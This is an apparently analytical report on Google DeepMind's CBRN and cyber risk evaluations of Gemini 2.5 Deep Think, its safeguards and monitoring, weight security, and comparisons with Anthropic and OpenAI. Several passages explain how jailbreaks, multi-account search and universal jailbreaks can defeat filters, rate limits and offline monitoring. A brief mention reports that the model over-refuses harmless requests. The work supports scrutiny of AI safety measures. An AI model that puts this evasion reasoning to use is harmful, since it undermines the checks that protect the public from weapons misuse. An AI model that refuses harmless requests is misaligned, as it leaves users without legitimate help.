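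According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, a version that needed hours per problem had reached gold-medal level, and Google gave it only to selected mathematicians and researchers. The public version was much faster and reached bronze level.

Differences of this kind led Google to run its full set of safety tests. 2.5 Pro already had much of the technical knowledge about weapons, but it couldn't reliably get a user through the hardest steps. Better planning and reasoning could plausibly help with that, even though a gain in mathematics doesn't add to a model's knowledge of weapons.

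Google tested Deep Think without the extra safeguards it added at launch. The results therefore describe what the model could do, and an ordinary user would have had more trouble getting the same help.

### The multiple-choice tests

Google reasons that a model is less likely to help cause severe harm if it can't answer multiple-choice questions covering knowledge an attacker would need. Because this knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, a model that answers every question correctly may or may not be dangerous.

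Google DeepMind published results on three outside benchmarks as examples. It shuffled the order of the answers and averaged 100 runs so that a bias toward, say, the first option would not distort the score. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three.

The tests differ a lot in how closely they resemble an attacker's work, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI. The table draws on their account.

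| Test | What it covers | Limits as a measure of danger |
|---|---|---|
| VMQA, an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratory work | Written questions only |
| LAB-Bench (three parts) | Laboratory protocols, cloning and DNA or protein sequences | Measures general usefulness in research; the errors in the protocol questions are artificial |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), biology and chemistry | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions on hazardous knowledge | Often resembles a science quiz; its makers wanted to test ways of removing knowledge from models |

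The protocol questions in LAB-Bench illustrate the problem. They ask models to find mistakes inserted into published protocols, but as Ho and Berg point out, a real attacker could look up the correct version. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models refuse biological requests, likewise describes LAB-Bench as a measure of scientific usefulness rather than of risk alone.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to the difficulties of real laboratory work. Its main developers were the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked its 322 questions, many of which require practical knowledge that is hard to find online. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the average expert scored 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3, the best model, scored 43.8 percent. All but one of the leading models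 beat the experts. o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

The low scores come partly from the format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe questions with 4 to 10 statements each, where the person or model has to identify every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting a question with n statements entirely right is

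q^n

With five statements per question, the experts' score of 22 percent corresponds to a q of about 0.74 and the model's 44 percent to about 0.85. The model's score is double the experts', but on this simplified calculation it judges single statements correctly only moderately more often. Random guessing would get 1 question in 32 right.

Google instead used a single-choice version, on which random guessing scores much higher. With four options, for example, one guess in four would be correct. Gemini's scores on that version therefore can't be compared with the 22.1 and 43.8 percent figures.

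Outscoring virologists on this test also doesn't show that a model can do virology. The experts got more than three quarters of the questions wrong but can still do their jobs, presumably because in a laboratory they can ask a colleague or try again.

### How well test scores track real danger

According to Ho and Berg, who were writing before Deep Think, the best models were close to the maximum score on two of the three benchmarks by June 2025. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg also estimated that benchmarks made up about 80 percent of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50 percent at OpenAI and 40 percent at Anthropic.

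A test that can only rule out danger, through low scores, stops being useful once every new model scores near the top. Google then needs another way to tell whether a knowledgeable model is dangerous.

A model with a high score is dangerous only if its knowledge reaches the person using it and that person can apply it in physical work.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use that knowledge by giving them difficult biology tasks on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, compared with 22.2 percent for experts. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds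 ratio, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

So novices do gain much of the models' knowledge, but not all of it, since on many tests the models did better alone than novices did with their help. The evidence on virology questions is also limited, because only ten people, all without a science background, took the written and multiple-choice tests.

On one long virology task, novices with AI scored 53.4 percent and those without it scored 58.2 percent, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance. That would fit Google's description of 2.5 Pro as a model that brings scattered procedures together, which is little help to someone who already has the right document. The result is uncertain, though, because the human participants' instructions left out a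 required section and the models sometimes refused to answer.

There is less evidence that written knowledge carries over into the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict whether someone can complete laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigor, and calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. One such experiment, a trial with 153 novices reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no significant gain in completed laboratory work.

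Automation may narrow this gap. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks that included writing code for laboratory robots. In three laboratory checks, code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequence. The agents did well on tasks that drew on published knowledge and documented methods, and worse on one that required new reasoning. A person with a suitable robot would need less manual skill, but many attackers with few resources presumably wouldn't have one.

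Benchmark scores are therefore more useful for noticing change than for measuring danger. Deep Think's higher scores gave Google good reason to look more closely, but they couldn't show how near the model was to a level defined by an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

### Open-ended questions

In Google's second kind of test, which is closer to real use, its specialists asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a layperson might ask, while others were questions that mostly people with a doctorate and many years of experience could ask or answer. The questions covered different attackers, equipment and intended harms. Domain experts then judged how accurate, complete and usable the answers were.

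Deep Think often answered the same questions in more detail than earlier models, and sometimes more accurately. In some domains, a few answers were precise, realistic and potentially usable. But the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

Google had reported almost the same finding about 2.5 Pro in June, and gave it as the reason that model had not reached the CCL. For Deep Think, Google reported the same weakness but left open whether the model had reached the CCL. As Google summarized them, the results on the open-ended questions can't by themselves explain the different verdicts. Google published no grades, however, so Deep Think may have improved more than the similar wording suggests.

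### The fifteen experts

The larger change was an additional exercise in which Google DeepMind had 8 internal and 7 external experts test Deep Think on specific scenarios. It chose the scenarios using early signs from its regular tests and the model's current performance. The experts looked at every part of the harm journey from the position of an attacker with few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would increase such an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

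The experts estimated that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Google says this exercise and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It doesn't explain how it weighed general capabilities, or how much uplift the experts would have had to report for the model to reach the threshold.

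Of all Google's evidence, these estimates come closest to what the CCL is about, because they concern an attacker's chance of success and not the quality of an answer. They are hard to interpret, however. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so its overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here each s is the chance of completing a stage once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Take an invented attack with five stages and a 30 percent chance of success at each:

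| Effect of the model | Overall chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.24% | – |
| Chance doubles at two stages | 0.97% | 4 times |
| Chance doubles at all five stages | 7.8% | 32 times |

Substantial uplift at two stages makes this attack four times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 99 times out of 100. The CCL's definition does not make clear whether a fourfold rise from such a low starting point would count as the "substantial increase" it requires. If one stage is practically impossible for the attacker, such as when it requires restricted material, help with the other stages makes almost no difference. Google acknowledges that real attacks require specialized skills and restricted tools and materials, and that they often fail.

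The added risk also depends on an attacker's chance of success without the model, and Google says the experts' estimates of that chance varied. If it is 1 in 100, a fourfold increase adds 3 percentage points. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same increase adds 0.003 percentage points. Two experts could therefore agree on how much the model multiplies an attacker's chance and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

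Expert judgment can also be wrong. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to raise novices' completion rate from 12 to 27 percent, but the actual rates were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Experts can easily overestimate what a novice would gain because they know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Google's exercise could not have corrected such an error because it had no comparison group attempting the same tasks with web searches alone.

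Erring in this direction is acceptable for an early warning, because a false alarm leads Google to do some extra testing and add safeguards, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model in public use. The same reasoning applies to picking scenarios where the model already looked strong, but it means the experts' findings don't describe the model's average performance across all possible attacks.

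The new exercise makes it hard to tell how much had changed since June. Google reports it for Deep Think but not for 2.5 Pro, and writes that its evolving methods had made it better at identifying areas of significant uplift. Some of the apparent jump may therefore come from a more sensitive test, and the same experts might have found substantial uplift at some stages with 2.5 Pro too. Google could have settled this by having them examine 2.5 Pro, and the answer would have mattered because that model was already in wide use.

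### What outside testers found, and the gap in chemistry

The outside testers' interim results on CBRN were mixed. The model broke down complex questions and handled abstraction well, planned better than its predecessors, and sometimes gave specific, actionable technical help. But its answers varied, and some contained errors or inconsistencies that only an expert would notice. Google summarized this as some increase in capability, with some of the same limitations as before.

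Hidden errors matter most for the people whom CBRN Uplift Level 1 concerns. An untrained attacker might follow a wrong step that a specialist would spot and correct, and fail without understanding why. The errors the testers found are therefore evidence that the model had not reached the CCL. They are little evidence against the alert, which requires much less than a complete and reliable set of instructions.

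Google's own tests covered the four CBRN domains unevenly. Google ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks and relied on outside testers to cover them.

| Evidence on Deep Think | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published multiple-choice results | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google's open-ended questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| The fifteen experts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
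| Outside testing, interim | Not reported separately | Included, but not reported separately | Not reported separately |

The only published internal evidence on chemistry is thus a multiple-choice test that, in Ho and Berg's view, often reads like a quiz. Google has not said whether the experts' scenarios included chemistry, or which domain set off the alert. Its phrase "certain CBRN scenarios and stages" could describe a model that gives worrying help with one kind of weapon and very little with the others.

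Google withholds the details of its threat models, which describe who might attack, how, and which steps are difficult. It says this is to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, since a list of the steps where an AI model helps most would be useful to an attacker.

It doesn't cover everything that is missing, though. Ho and Berg write that AI companies in general often leave out important details that seem unlikely to be dangerous, such as how they drew out a model's abilities and who did the red-teaming. Google published the number of experts, and it could probably also have published the range of their estimates or the average increase without naming a weapon or a step. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether "substantial" uplift means one and a half times or fifty times.

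### What Google said about the CCL

In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind makes three statements about CBRN Uplift Level 1:

- The model has reached the alert threshold.
- More evaluation is necessary to determine whether it has reached the CCL.
- Google "cannot rule out" that it has reached the CCL.

A model can reach the alert threshold and still be safely below the CCL, as Google judged Deep Think to be for cyber. For CBRN, Google called for more evaluation, so it had not reached a final verdict. Taken alone, this could have meant only that some routine work was unfinished and that every result so far put the model well below the CCL.

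After examining Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google could not rule out that the model had already reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN. Google gave this as its reason for launching the model with additional safeguards.

The invented scale from the safety buffer discussion, with the alert at 60 and the CCL at 80, makes the difference easier to see. No test measures these abilities exactly, so Google's estimate of them is better pictured as a range than as a single score.

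| Plausible range | Verdict | Case in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 45–55 | Alert not met | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CBRN |
| 65–75 | Alert met, CCL not reached | Deep Think, cyber |
| 65–85 | Alert met, CCL not ruled out | Deep Think, CBRN, in August |
| 82–90 | CCL reached | None of these models |

Deep Think's cyber and CBRN results both set off an alert. Google believed that some of the safety buffer was left for cyber, but it couldn't be sure that any was left for CBRN.

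In the summary table of Deep Think's August 2025 model card, Google wrote that it needed more evaluation for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It entered "CCL not reached" for the six other capability levels it had assessed. Google first placed the model below the CBRN level in November, so it is wrong to say that in August it reported Deep Think as over the CBRN alert threshold but below the CCL.

Google had no doubt that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but it hadn't settled whether the model had reached the CCL, so saying that it had would also be wrong. Some press coverage blurred the two thresholds. The Decoder wrote that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, and that in practice this meant it could significantly aid attackers with few resources. Significant aid to such attackers is part of the definition of the CCL.

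Anthropic had used similar reasoning a few months earlier. It launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the level of CBRN risk the protections were designed for. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified, even though they did not find strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Existing tests showed that the danger was plausible but did not establish it. Both companies acted on that possibility because a developer that waited for proof could easily release a dangerous model in the meantime.

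## What Google did in response to the alerts

Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available after the cyber alert and released Deep Think after the CBRN alert. It reported no pause in either case and responded with further testing and added safeguards. It described its safeguards against CBRN misuse in some detail but barely described those against cyber misuse.

### The cyber response plan

By 9 May 2025, Google DeepMind had "accelerated" its work on mitigations (safeguards) and was setting up a response plan that included more frequent testing. On 1 August, it reported that it had deployed mitigations and was still testing more often. In November, it said it would continue to deploy the mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro, and judged that they substantially reduced the risk.

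Google published little else about the plan. None of the three documents identifies a safeguard that Google added because of the cyber alert, or the models and products that received one. Google also hasn't said which of its councils approved the plan, though its framework calls for such approval.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes the general options. Most of its response plans focus on protecting the model's weights from theft and countering misuse of the released model. Measures against misuse include training the model to behave safely, filtering requests and detecting abuse. Google presumably used some of these for cyber, but its documents don't confirm which.

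Only safeguards, not more frequent testing, can reduce the help that a hacker can already get from the current model. The lack of detail about the safeguards therefore matters more than the lack of a published testing schedule.

Google reported cyber results for four versions of Gemini 2.5 released between late March and 1 August, about one every six weeks. But each set of results came with a release, so the dates may just reflect Google's product schedule. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro is a little better because Google tested several versions of that model during development.

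Google probably has an estimate of how well the cyber safeguards work. In November, Google DeepMind said it had used its model of attack costs to make such estimates, among other things. Suppose an unprotected model would halve the cost of an attack, and safeguards block four fifths of that help. The attack would then cost 90 percent of the original amount instead of 50 percent. Google could publish such an estimate without telling attackers which requests get through.

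### The CBRN safeguards on Deep Think

The Deep Think safeguards start from threat modeling. Experts inside and outside Google worked out how an attacker with few resources might cause mass casualties and which steps are the key bottlenecks, so that Google could concentrate on blocking help with those steps. Threat modeling only guides the other safeguards, so if the experts overlooked a route to an attack, those safeguards may not cover it. Google says it keeps revising the threat models, but it has published no assessment of how complete they are.

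Google then tries to block dangerous answers both in the model, usually by training it to refuse, and in the surrounding system, usually with separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs. Google says the methods it used for Deep Think block material help with CBRN attacks while affecting harmless answers as little as possible, and that it can update them quickly, but it doesn't say which methods they are.

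Attackers can try to get past such defenses with a jailbreak, a way of writing requests that makes a model ignore its restrictions. They can also break a dangerous project into questions that a student or researcher might ask. Google DeepMind says its blocking measures and rate limits together make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information, but it does not say how many dangerous requests the measures block.

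The card does give some figures on general content safety. In automated text tests, Deep Think's rate of policy violations was 16.3 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe was also 9.9 points lower, and Google says the model sometimes refuses harmless requests. But these tests cover policies on topics such as hate speech and harassment, so they provide little evidence about whether a determined attacker could get help with a weapon.

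Rate limits cap the number of requests a user can make in a given period. They slow the search for a jailbreak much more than the use of one. With a hypothetical limit of 10 requests a day, someone who needs 2,000 attempts to find a working jailbreak would take more than six months to find it, but could then ask 60 questions with it in six days. An attacker could shorten the search by spreading it over several accounts, or skip it by getting a jailbreak from someone else. Google doesn't state the actual limits in the card.

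The limits are part of a broader argument about time. Google points out that making a CBRN weapon is a long process, and that an attacker would need many exchanges with the model to make substantial progress. Each exchange is another chance to catch the attacker. If the safeguards catch a harmful exchange with probability d, and the exchanges are independent, the chance of getting through n of them unnoticed is

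(1 − d)^n

Even if d is only 5 percent, an attacker who needs 60 exchanges has less than a 5 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. But the exchanges may not be independent, because a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field, can defeat the same defenses repeatedly. If it lowers d to 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance of completing all 60 exchanges unnoticed rises to 94 percent. The argument from many exchanges therefore depends on how well Google can find and close such jailbreaks.

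Google monitors Deep Think offline by analyzing past conversations separately from the live system. An automated first tier flags possible misuse, and a second tier of human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examines what was flagged. Offline checks can be slower and more powerful than live ones because no user is waiting for an answer. They also help Google see which dangerous requests its live defenses missed.

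The second tier is necessary because attackers are rare. If 10 of the 10 million conversations in a month involve a real attempt to build a weapon, a first tier that catches 90 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would give reviewers 9 real cases among about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would need enough time and expertise to recognize the 9, and they would not see the tenth because the first tier missed it.

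Offline monitoring can't take back an answer a user has already received. It works best against a project that takes weeks and does little to stop someone who needs only one missing detail. Google has not published how many cases the first tier catches, how many false alarms it produces or how long a review takes.

When reviewers confirm a serious case, Google may disable the account. This can stop an attacker partway through a project, but the attacker keeps whatever the model has already provided and can try to open another account or use another company's model. Google cautiously describes "potential" enforcement for "egregious" misuse. The card was published at launch, so it unsurprisingly doesn't include the number of accounts closed.

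Google also has its safeguards red-teamed and uses the results to improve them. CBRN specialists try to obtain dangerous answers, while other testers look for universal jailbreaks and for ones tailored to a single question. This testing can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain, especially since many more people can look for them after release. Google did not report how long its testers tried, what they found or how much of it was fixed before launch.

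The most useful missing result is a comparison of the model with and without its safeguards. If the fifteen experts had repeated their exercise with the safeguards on, Google could have reported how much of the uplift remained.

The card also doesn't say whether Google added the same safeguards to 2.5 Pro. If Google didn't, someone Deep Think refused could have tried 2.5 Pro, which already gave attackers some help.

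### The safety case

Google's framework requires a safety case when a model reaches the CBRN level. Google prepared one for Deep Think although it had not determined that the model had reached that level. This was sensible because Google could not rule out that it had.

The case has to cover the likelihood and consequences of misuse and how robust the safeguards are. After release, Google DeepMind updates the case with new red-teaming results and revised threat models, and may change the safeguards.

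Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that also makes release decisions for Gemini models, reviewed the safety case for Deep Think before launch. Google did not publish the safety case or the council's reasons. The launch implies that the council found the case adequate, but Google DeepMind states only that the council reviewed it.

Google hasn't disclosed how the argument runs, but a simple version of any such case would need to estimate four quantities:

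added harm = N × b × u × H

Here N is the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack, b is the share who get dangerous help despite the safeguards, u is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, and H is the harm from a successful attack. The expert exercise gave Google evidence on u, and red-teaming gives it evidence on b, which blocking and monitoring are meant to reduce.

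If all else stays the same, safeguards that stop 90 percent of would-be attackers reduce the added harm tenfold, and safeguards that stop 99 percent reduce it a hundredfold. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, that difference could determine whether a release is acceptable. Google says that the safeguards "address the risks", but without an estimate of the share of attackers they stop, outsiders can't tell how much risk Google thought would remain.

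Google did not report a safety case for cyber, where it had judged Deep Think to be below the CCL.

### Protection against theft

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without Google's filters, monitoring or account checks, and may be able to train the refusals out of it. The safeguards against misuse therefore work only as long as Google keeps the weights secure.

In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind says its security was already in line with RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2), the level its framework recommends for both uplift CCLs. Google announced no security upgrade in response to the CBRN alert. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines SL2 as one of five security levels, drawing on interviews with 32 experts.

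| Level | Attackers whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a company would need. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, requires physical security keys for sensitive access, and logs every sensitive interaction. It also guards its data centers and hires outsiders to test its defenses. SL2 does not cover theft by insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

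Google's claim is hard to check against this list because Google DeepMind says in the framework that it refers to RAND's security principles, not the concrete measures. This is partly justified, since RAND offers the measures as guidance and expects them to change. Google also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended level. Still, outsiders can infer from "aligned with SL2" what kind of attacker Google means to stop, but not which defenses it has.

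As Google argues, attackers with few resources in the CBRN domain probably couldn't steal the model's weights, but they wouldn't have to do it themselves. A criminal group or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and then anyone with suitable computers could run the model. Google accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, so it matters most who could cause one.

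SL2 is harder to justify for cyber because the CCL concerns attackers who are already fairly well resourced, and some of them could presumably mount an attack on Google that SL2 can't stop. Google accepts this risk on the grounds that better AI may also strengthen cyber defense, which leaves the net harm from a theft unclear, and that higher security slows innovation.

SL2 also seems to be common. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, guesses that most leading AI companies are just completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but stresses that the companies don't publish this information.

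### What Gemini 3 Pro may and may not help with

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards for both cyber and CBRN, although the model had set off only the cyber alert. Google DeepMind says its guardrails "may include" filters on requests, training toward safe answers, and other processing of inputs, wording that doesn't specify which of these the model has.

Google's rules about content are clearer. They prohibit answers that give concrete help with an attack, but allow answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model may also respond to requests for educational, research or defensive purposes.

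In the cyber domain, the model may analyze publicly known exploits and vulnerabilities and discuss how to write secure code. It may also answer general questions about attack techniques, as long as the request doesn't target a specific organization and the answer provides little uplift. Google gives the example of a common code-disguising method that anyone can find online.

The purpose of a request is hard to verify. A security tester and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, and the criminal can leave out the target's name. The low-uplift condition helps because it applies whatever reason the user gives. It could lead the model to refuse to write a new exploit even when the user names no target. Google doesn't give this example, but it is important because writing an exploit for a known vulnerability is one of the bottleneck tasks in Google's own cyber benchmark.

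Judging answers one at a time can also miss uplift, because each answer may contain only textbook material while the user gains from the model selecting the right pieces and putting them in order. Google had found this kind of uplift in 2.5 Pro's answers on CBRN. Filters that consider a whole conversation could catch some of it, but Google doesn't say whether its filters do.

A fairly permissive policy makes more sense for cyber than for CBRN. Many people need concrete knowledge of attacks to protect their own systems, so a model that refused to provide it would hinder defenders as well as attackers. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with the hardest steps in making a weapon of mass destruction.

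Google also lists several defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that the model follows them. These defenses mainly protect users from outsiders and don't address the threat behind the two alerts, where the user is the attacker.

Google again reports that internal and external red teams tested the safeguards as a whole, but it gives no results. The Gemini 3 Pro report is less detailed than the Deep Think card in some respects. It doesn't describe usage monitoring, account enforcement or a safety case, and it lists types of security measures without naming a RAND level. Google may well have kept the monitoring and enforcement, and its rules didn't require a safety case for a model below the CCLs.

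### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded to similar evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model under similar uncertainty shortly before Deep Think. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4 in May, gives a much fuller account than Google's. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic requires them for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use CBRN weapons.

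Anthropic decided to protect its next top model before it learned that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN-related tests and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had concluded that the next one might come close to the threshold, and it wanted to have the safeguards ready and to practice running them. Google's documents don't show whether it prepared the Deep Think safeguards before the alert or afterward.

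OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that can carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. In July, OpenAI decided to treat it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did so, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), because the model could potentially help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu said publicly that the company had no definitive evidence of this but had switched on the safeguards anyway (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, the same way.

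| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google: Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2025 | May | July | August |
| Whom the threshold concerns | People with a basic technical background | Novices | Actors with few resources |
| Evidence that the model had reached it | Not conclusive | Not conclusive | Not conclusive |
| Live protection | Classifiers that check requests and answers | Refusals and rules that block risky content | Unspecified measures in and around the model, plus rate limits |
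| Further checks | Offline monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, searches of forums and black markets | Expert review of flagged requests, monitoring for misuse | Offline monitoring with expert review, account enforcement, red-teaming |

The three companies acted on much the same kind of evidence and chose broadly similar safeguards. All three acted as a precaution, so their decisions only weakly confirm that the danger was real.

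Anthropic explains its live protection in far more detail than Google does. It uses additional language models, called classifiers, to check what users ask and what Claude answers. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into three categories (prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but are relevant to weapons) and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which is narrower than the scope of the CBRN safeguards Google describes.

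Anthropic's system is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, especially those that yield "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" on most questions in a field, as Anthropic's separate report on these safeguards puts it. It does not aim to block every isolated fact, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. This focus follows from a premise Google also uses, that an attacker needs help over a long period.

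When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. One method is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier on them. Anthropic also lets vetted organizations bypass some of the blocks for legitimate work. Google describes no such exemption for Deep Think, so a biologist wrongly refused by the model may have no alternative.

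Anthropic says that testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it identified fixes for them. This is more informative than Google's statement that red-teaming takes place. But the main ASL-3 report doesn't give a failure rate for the classifiers either, so readers can't compare Anthropic's safeguards with Google's numerically.

The companies also differed in how many of their models they protected. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under its ordinary ASL-2 protections because it had found smaller improvements in that model. If the classifiers blocked a user on Opus 4, the user could switch to a weaker Claude model, much as a Deep Think user could switch to 2.5 Pro.

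Google and Anthropic differ most clearly in how they protect model weights from theft. Anthropic describes its ASL-2 security as a defense against opportunistic theft, which is close to RAND's definition of SL2. For Opus 4, it moved to ASL-3, which is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. On paper, Google considered security roughly equivalent to ASL-2 sufficient for Deep Think, shortly after Anthropic had adopted the higher level for Opus 4. Google's actual security may be better than it claims.

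Anthropic's upgrade was part of a program of more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. Anthropic calls its limits preliminary and expects them to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before someone notices.

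Even ASL-3 has large gaps. It does not aim to stop either states that specifically target Anthropic or employees with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of it there.

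## The September 2025 redefinition and the end of the CBRN alert

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) redefined both uplift levels on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after Google released Deep Think. The table compares the old and new definitions part by part. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, did not trigger the CBRN alert.

| Level | Part of the definition | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
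|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Who gets the help | A low-resourced actor | Low to medium resourced actors |
| CBRN | The help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| CBRN | The result | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| CBRN | Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |
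| Cyber | The help | Significant assistance with high-impact attacks | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks |
| Cyber | The result | Attacks cost a tenth as much, or less | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber | Baseline | AI tools of 2024 | No generative AI |

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the post announcing the new version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google "sharpened" the definitions to identify the critical threats that call for the strictest governance and safeguards. They don't mention Deep Think or its alert. Google has not published the reference scenarios or a figure for "severe scale".

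### Stricter, looser or impossible to tell

Some of the changes make the test stricter by making a level easier for a model to reach. The CBRN level now counts help for people with moderate resources as well as for people with few. It no longer mentions laboratory protocols, so help with planning or obtaining materials can count too. For cyber, Google moved the baseline from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI, so savings that a 2024 chatbot already offered now count. Google DeepMind makes this change in a footnote to the CBRN definition, where it is easy to miss.

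Other changes loosen the test. Help with a CBRN attack now counts only if the attack fits one of the reference scenarios, although Google says it will keep looking for new ones. Google also dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which covered models that make attacks on poorly defended organizations very cheap. Such a model now reaches a cyber level only if the attacks have a high impact and add enough expected harm.

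The change in the required result matters most, but outsiders can't tell whether it makes the test stricter or looser, because that depends on how much harm Google regards as severe. The tenfold cost reduction was the only number in either of the old definitions. Under the new cyber definition, a model that cuts costs by a factor of three might reach the level if many more attackers could then afford a serious attack, while one that cuts costs tenfold might stay below it if defenders adapt quickly.

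Version 3.0 also no longer mentions the option of pausing a model's release or development in response to an alert. But it is stricter about models that reach a CCL, because Google must now approve a safety case before any external release, not just before general availability. If a model is below every CCL, Google automatically treats its severe risk as acceptable. Where Google sets a CCL therefore matters more, and moving the CCL also moves the alert.

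Version 3.0 also allows Google to consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding little risk. This affects what Google has to do after a model reaches a level, but not whether the model has reached it, which Google still judges against a world without generative AI.

### How a more capable model can stay below the line

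Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For a single scenario, the additional expected harm from a model is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of attempts per year, p₀ is an attacker's chance of success without AI, p₁ is the chance with the model, and H is the number of deaths if the attack succeeds.

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 5,000 people, and that the CCL corresponds to 10 additional expected deaths a year and the alert to 5. These figures are invented.

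| Model and attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with the model | Additional expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, few resources | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Later model, few resources | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 4 |
| Later model, moderate resources | 10 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 10 |

The later model makes attackers with few resources five times as likely to succeed. Under version 2.0, that could easily have counted as a "substantial increase" in their ability to cause mass casualties. But it adds 4 expected deaths a year, which isn't enough to set off the alert under version 3.0.

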